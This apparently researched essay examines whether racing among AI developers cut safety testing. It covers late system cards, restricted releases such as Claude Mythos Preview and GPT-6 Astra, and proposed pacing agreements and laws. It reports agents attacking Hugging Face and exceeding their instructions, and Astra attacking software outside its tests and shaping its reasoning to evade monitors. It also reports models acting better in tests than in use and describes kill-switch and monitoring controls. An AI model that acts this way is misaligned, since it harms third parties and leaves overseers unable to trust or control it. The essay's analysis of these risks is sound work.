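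Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October, four months after a similar suit by Florida, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but they also say it moved from one release to the next without enough testing. Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents, and the states cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa's claim concerns harm caused by a test, so testing the agents for longer without better containment could have made things worse.

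Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Piedmont Exedra reports that she and two other witnesses suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Sworn testimony from a named person deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, but Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and OpenAI's mission is a much broader subject than the testing of one model.

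### Late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as its most intelligent model so far. It did not publish a model card (Google's term for a system card) until 16 April. Tulsee Doshi, who managed the product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental, and that it had already done safety tests and red-teaming. But anyone could use the model, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

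In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international promise to be open about its testing. The delay also meant that at least one significant result was published late. Google's fuller report on the Gemini 2.5 models showed that the Pro version had reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the danger level itself.

xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety document at all. A day earlier its chatbot on the social network X, which was still running an older model, had praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code that gave the chatbot its instructions, which had been live for 16 hours. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the handling of Grok's safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for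 dangerous capabilities. It published a model card on 20 August.

Researchers at rival companies have an obvious interest in criticising xAI, and their own employers have also been late.

| Release | Date | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
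| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | n/a |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | None |

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no card of its own because it was not a frontier model.

A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, because a company may need weeks to write up tests it has already finished. GPT-4o had the longest delay in the table, yet OpenAI finished the model's framework tests before the launch. But outsiders can't tell whether tests were late until the card appears, and by then millions of people may be using the model.

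### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 to excellent reviews. On 1 December, Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo obtained by several news organisations that the company was in a "code red" and would postpone work on advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that some OpenAI employees had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 and that executives had overruled them. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its release.

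The memo is good evidence that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but poor evidence that OpenAI cut vetting. The employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, which does not necessarily mean safer, and OpenAI published its safety results on the day of the launch. No serious harm from GPT-5.2 has been traced to a missing test. According to the Journal, Altman also wanted to improve ChatGPT through better use of signals from users. This is more worrying, because OpenAI had blamed a signal of that kind for the flattering update only seven months earlier.

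### Three cases from 2026

In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any photograph on the site with Grok, and users began asking it to undress real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

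A tester could have found this fault in minutes, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. CNN reported, citing a source familiar with xAI, that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Competition may have encouraged xAI to offer what its rivals would not, but that would be a product decision. Longer testing would have changed nothing unless managers had wanted to act on the findings.

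On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk under its framework. Safety experts said that the framework therefore required protections against misalignment when OpenAI used the model widely internally, and that the company had not put them in place. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. OpenAI disputed that its rules required them in this case.

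Fortune (2026) reported in July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same protections. The attack makes their earlier warning seem better founded, but it involved other models and doesn't settle what the framework required in February. The dispute also shows a weakness in rules that a company writes for itself, since OpenAI both wrote the disputed sentence and decided what it meant.

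Apollo Research had too little time to formally assess the model Anthropic released that day. This is better evidence of hurried outside testing than most of the leaks about OpenAI, because it comes from the testers themselves. The two rivals' same-day releases suggest that each was watching the other, though neither has said so.

The third case is GPT-5.5. British testers broke its safeguards, and OpenAI had a fix but released the model in April even though the testers could not verify that the fix worked. This final check is the one most likely to be skipped or cut short when a launch date is already set.

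### How much was the race to blame?

Rivalry clearly affects when companies release their models. Google and Microsoft announced their chatbots a day apart, and both Google and OpenAI declared emergencies when a competitor pulled ahead. The evidence that rivalry also shortened testing is fairly good for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, because two newspapers reported it from different sources and the company conceded that GPT-4o's schedule was squeezed.

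It is much harder to show that a shortened test led to harm. OpenAI shortened its tests for catastrophic risks, but the reported harms involve flattery, delusions and self-harm, which those tests did not cover. A company under less pressure might have used the extra time to write better tests for long conversations, or to keep repeating its existing tests. Bing's behaviour in 2023 gave every developer a reason to study long conversations, but OpenAI did not develop an adequate test for them before releasing GPT-4o.

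In several of these cases, people had seen signs of trouble before the launch, but the companies went ahead anyway. Google's reviewers thought Bard was unsafe, a user in India had complained about Bing, and OpenAI's own testers felt uneasy about the flattering update. More time for testing would have helped only if the people who raised concerns had been able to stop the launch, or if their managers had been more willing to listen. Competition makes managers less willing to delay a launch over a vague worry, because when they expect a rival to launch soon, they want proof of a problem.

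The failures could also have happened without a race to AGI. Social media companies released products that harmed teenagers while competing for attention, and nobody thought the winner would gain a permanent lead. Schillace, unusually, mentioned a lasting advantage for coming first in his email, but even he was thinking of an ordinary technology market. None of the documents described here shows an executive cutting a test because AGI was near.

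OpenAI appears in more of these stories than any other developer, partly because more is known about it. It has the best-known chatbot, many former employees who speak publicly, and a growing number of lawsuits that force it to explain its actions. A company with loyal staff and no published test results could rush every release and leave little public record.

### What surveys find

Surveys that compare companies by the same criteria help correct for this. One of them, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), graded 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 promises, which included testing models before release. The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI, which has the longest list of reported lapses, scored highest, with 83%. A company that discloses more can rank high on both counts, because the survey rewarded disclosure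 and critics often use what a company has disclosed.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade AI developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, got a D or lower. According to the previous edition, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantial tests for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but it publishes its criteria and the evidence for each grade.

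The three leading companies also report the most testing, perhaps because they have more money and face more scrutiny. Several of those behind them publish very little. These results don't show that the companies racing hardest test least. A developer trying to catch up may feel that it must cut back on testing to compete, as the weaker teams do in Armstrong's model, but it may also have a smaller safety staff or care less about safety.

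AI companies' disclosures are not keeping up with the products they sell. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although some of the questions also changed. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in early 2026, covered 30 agents that people could already use. Of the 13 that could work with the least supervision, only four had any published safety tests of their behavior as agents.

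## When have developers held a model back?

The companies that rushed some releases have also delayed, restricted or cancelled others, most often in 2026. A developer can stop training a model, keep a finished one for its own staff, offer it only to selected customers, or release it with its most dangerous abilities blocked. Stopping training sets a developer back the most in a race to AGI because it delays every later model. A developer that keeps a finished model private loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

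### Early cases

OpenAI published only a smaller version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, and released the full model that November, according to *Too dangerous to release*. The nine-month wait cost OpenAI little revenue, since it was not yet selling access to its language models. It later tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, though Microsoft had given some people an early version through Bing five weeks earlier.

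In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years to allow more safety tests, pointing out that a developer can't take weights back after releasing them. It was the model's second delay. The same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site relaying TechCrunch. OpenAI released its own model less than a month later, so the delay probably did the company little lasting harm.

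### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video library, in a line of code that an automated tool had tested five million times. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It gave organisations $100 million in credits to check their systems, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

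The restriction was also good publicity. *Release tension* (2026) calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool" and describes an Asian bank whose board, days after the announcement, summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that holding the model back could benefit the company in the long run. Anthropic may have been sincerely worried and still have benefited. Anthropic's Logan Graham said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it gave up less than the headlines suggested.

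OpenAI caught up within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, but AISI's testers had needed only six hours to break them. Anthropic's caution therefore gave defenders a short head start. That can still be valuable, since attackers can't use a rival's model to exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

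The US government prompted two later restrictions. In June Anthropic withdrew access to its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive, and the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). These cases are weak evidence about voluntary restraint, but when a government restricts both rivals at once, each loses less ground to the other by delaying.

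### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's caution over Astra came after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring around its models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level under OpenAI's safety framework if it meets either of two conditions:

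- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The framework requires safeguards at this level during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included encrypting the model's weights and monitoring everything it did as an agent.

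OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September but judged the safeguards good enough for release. The company had already restarted a large training run on 28 August, after holding it back for longer than the original two weeks. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause delayed later models more than the one about to come out. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks", but without an original release date, outsiders can't work out how much time customers lost.

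Most customers did not get all of Astra's abilities. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work. A ChatGPT user could review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface would end, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitoring required a lot of computing power, which OpenAI could otherwise have sold.

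### Did outside testers say they could not tell whether Astra was safe?

80,000 Hours (2026), a charity that gives career advice and runs a podcast, claimed that OpenAI released the model even though its testers had said they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". The system card supports only part of this claim. Apollo Research said that the good behaviour it saw in three days of testing proved little about Astra's alignment either way. It was describing the limits of its own results, not judging every danger the model might pose.

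AISI did find specific misconduct. Astra attacked software projects outside its simulated exercises, though AISI was unsure how far this behavior would carry over to real settings. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI published further results. In these tests, Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

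This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most "aligned model". OpenAI had based the claim partly on a test in which agents facing very hard problems could cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed the test around the Hugging Face attack, the kind of failure it was working hardest to prevent. Astra may have learned to avoid that shortcut without becoming as careful elsewhere. OpenAI has since added a similar caution to the system card, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

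Astra's reasoning also became harder to monitor. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their private reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can, in principle, hide its plans from a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that most of this evidence came from tests in which Astra had been told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI's case for release therefore relied heavily on tests of conduct, even though both outside testers doubted how much their own such tests could prove.

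Before Astra, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* had warned that GPT-5 might behave better in tests than in use, and AISI said much the same about Mythos Preview. If developers waited until testers could rule this out, they could not release any of these models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the pauses in training

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, but it also made this model more dangerous.

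News outlets reported that OpenAI had delayed, shelved or scrapped GPT-6.1. In a statement on 18 November, OpenAI described a delay to give its developers time to bring the model up to its standards, according to Inc. Russia. By then it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. The September announcement came a day before a White House meeting about AI safety and OpenAI's developer conference, its biggest event of the year for software developers. OpenAI would hardly have disappointed customers just before the conference for publicity alone, although the timing was convenient.

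OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. This second pause lasted about a week.

Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It has also delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Delaying pretraining disrupts a company's work more than delaying a release, because its own researchers also have to wait for the new model.

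### What holding back cost

| What the developer held back | For how long | Who could use the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | No general release planned | Anthropic's staff and selected organisations |
| Some OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Two weeks, with one large run held until 28 August | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Several weeks" | OpenAI's staff, under new controls |
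| OpenAI's most advanced training, September | About a week | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 followed about seven weeks later | OpenAI has not made this clear |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | No plans to release | Anthropic's staff |

None of these delays seems to have done a company serious commercial damage. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that within about a week of Astra's release, demand had strained OpenAI's computers so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A short delay may cost a company little when it already has more customers than it can serve.

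OpenAI's rivals made use of the delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI explained Astra's restrictions, and *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. By November, Astra was slightly behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index. GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI ahead, but its scores are not public.

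According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation set it back against competitors. OpenAI gave no figure, and it had a reason to emphasize the setback because it was asking its rivals to accept shared rules. The setback was probably smaller than it would have been in another year, since Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at around the same time.

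80,000 Hours argues that a pause will set a company back further as AI takes over more AI research. Today a company that stops for a month lets its rivals gain roughly a month of progress. If a rival's AI could do research three times as fast as its people do now, the rival would gain three months' worth in the same pause. This would discourage pauses just as the systems became most dangerous. But the argument assumes that progress depends mainly on research labour. A rival with thousands of AI systems doing research would still have to wait for chips and for long experiments to finish.

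### What the companies' rules say about rivals

The most generous rule is the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival that comes close to AGI first. The promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. It left the details to agreements that the companies would negotiate case by case. OpenAI could therefore easily avoid helping, because it can always doubt a competitor's values.

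OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to respond in the opposite direction. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. 80,000 Hours gives the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which is not OpenAI's wording and leaves out the conditions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before making any change it would:

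- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed;
- announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can reduce the danger less once a comparable model is available without them. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can get help from an unguarded model has little need to defeat OpenAI's filters. The reasoning fails for a model that misbehaves by itself, because a second uncontrolled agent adds to the danger from the first. Astra raised both concerns, so a rival's release of a comparable unguarded model would have justified relaxing only some of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI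 safety standoff* (2026), so the clause may change.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

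That is a serious argument, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs support it when a country or company is sure that its rival will race. But the leading companies are now so close that none may have a significant lead. The exception could apply most of the time, including in a tight race, where competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic maintains that its commitment to scaling safely has not changed, and its pauses that summer show that it would still hold back some work without such a pledge.

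The Astra case is better evidence that written rules can work. OpenAI had defined the Critical level before any model reached it, and when Astra came close, its framework required safeguards that slowed the company down. OpenAI still decided for itself when those safeguards were good enough.

### Held back from the public but used inside

Developers can use a model internally without releasing it. In August Anthropic described one, called Model 2, that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data, but Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell. OpenAI likewise produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes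 problem with a model that was more powerful than Astra and unavailable to customers.

This prevents strangers from using the model to attack anyone, but the model can still cause harm itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, where they had fewer safeguards than a public product. Internal use also helps a company build its next model, so a developer can hold back every release and still race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes harder to sustain as the gap between what companies have and what they reveal grows longer.

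Axios reported in late November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted whether the companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The employees worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get round restrictions to earn its reward, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware adds that some employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

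The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot test the models they described. But some of their account fits what OpenAI has said publicly. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and the Astra system card reports a drop in monitors' ability to follow the model's reasoning. None of this shows how common such views are among the thousands of people at the two companies.

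OpenAI told Axios in reply that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's first point is right, and it weakens the case for counting an unreleased model as a safety success.

OpenAI has started to build stronger controls for internal use. On 9 November it announced *Control Room*, a system that tracks research jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The models also stop if Control Room fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.

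The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system has decided to act, so Control Room is little help against misconduct that nobody notices. OpenAI has published no independent tests of it and no figures on how often it has stopped a job, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Customers, rivals and independent researchers can look for faults that the developer missed once a model is public, but they have to rely on what the company chooses to report about a model it keeps internal.

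## Could agreements or laws ease the pressure?

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Since the summer of 2026, leading developers have therefore proposed limits that would apply to all of them, and lawmakers have begun to regulate frontier models. Whether a measure eases the pressure on vetting depends on four questions:

- Does it bind every developer that could plausibly win the race?
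- Can outsiders check whether developers comply?
- Does skipping vetting cost a developer more than the delay would?
- Does it limit how fast developers go, or only add to their paperwork?

### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan among the signatories.

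The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comment by Dean Ball, who signed the letter, saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Asking for tools first is still sensible, because a company that fears its rivals will put little trust in a promise it can't verify.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

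In the first step of Amodei's September 2026 plan, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, so that outsiders could check training and internal use as well as finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

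Only the first step has begun, and Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly because both want to protect their research secrets. Evaluators may also lack independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but an auditor that depends on one client for that much money has a reason to please it.

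Even a fully independent evaluator can't slow a company down without the power to stop some of its work. Embedded evaluators are most useful for enforcing other limits, because they can see training runs that nobody outside the company knows about.

Anthropic has also set itself some limits. It has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Google has not slowed down in the same way, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic can also change these limits. When it sold shares to the public in November, it told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as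 Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether it works, and a committee of independent directors makes sure someone fixes the problems.

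The accord covers training as well as release, which is an advantage over rules that apply only at launch. But it has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could hire a lenient auditor, give it three days with each model, and still claim to have complied.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so the accord may become more demanding. It also leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. For now, it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Trump told the signatories that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In formal models of a race, developers are most tempted to cut vetting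 when they believe this.

### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more ambitious proposal on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor them better. They would measure that level partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

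Before each token of a test passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers take the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or about 2.15, where lower is better. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

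OpenAI's test passage is a collection of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. The table shows the figures Pachocki published, with perplexity calculated assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
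| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models he expects next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

If developers chose a limit of 0.70, for example, each would measure its model during pretraining and stop at that score until the industry reached an agreed safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning. He did not propose a first limit or a date.

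Such a limit would cover models that a company keeps for its own staff, which a rule about releases would not. It would also work better than a limit on computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. Perplexity measures much of that improvement.

Developers could get round a limit on pretraining in several ways, some of which don't require cheating. The easiest is to improve the model after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. Developers facing a limit would also have good reason to move their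 chips to reinforcement learning, which some of their employees already fear can teach models to evade restrictions.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 190. If one model's tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.76. If the other uses longer tokens and needs only 200, its score is 0.95, and it appears less capable. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead. Both models would then score about 0.27 bits per byte.

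The choice of test passage also matters. Developers normally want a low score, but under a limit they would want a high one, to make their models look worse than they are. A company could therefore favour a test on material that was rare in its model's training data. OpenAI's code would be a poor common test because rivals' models may have been trained on less code like it than OpenAI's were. The passage would have to be varied, secret and held by someone other than the companies.

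Research on smaller models gives the idea some support. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and found that those with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on 12 tasks, whatever their size. But all the models used the same data, tokeniser and design, and rival companies share none of these. Developers also can't tell from the loss which abilities will appear next. Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance what would emerge at each level, and that small improvements may bring larger jumps in ability as the loss approaches its unknown minimum.

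Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's tokeniser and test passage. Such disclosure is useful even without a limit, because it gives rivals and governments an early sign of how fast pretraining is improving. Developers could trust a limit only if it used capability evaluations and reinforcement learning records as well as perplexity, and if embedded evaluators checked all three.

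### What the laws require before release

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the role outside evaluators played. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

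SB 53 makes it risky for a company to promise tests and then skip them, but it sets no minimum amount of testing. The company writes its own framework and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its real safety policy, so even a company that supports the law may treat the two as different exercises. The $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the cost of delay, since a company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in that much about every ten minutes.

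New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. After amendments in early 2026, it uses the same thresholds and requires developers to publish a framework and to issue a report when they release a model. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers removed the provision most likely to delay a launch, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic has also backed SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups that bill with the California and New York measures as a transparency bill.

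California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Certification would be voluntary, so the bill set no deadline for compliance and no fine for staying out. The legal protection could give developers a reason to vet their models carefully, but only if the certifiers were strict. Since developers would choose among certifiers, a certifier might attract more business by being lenient.

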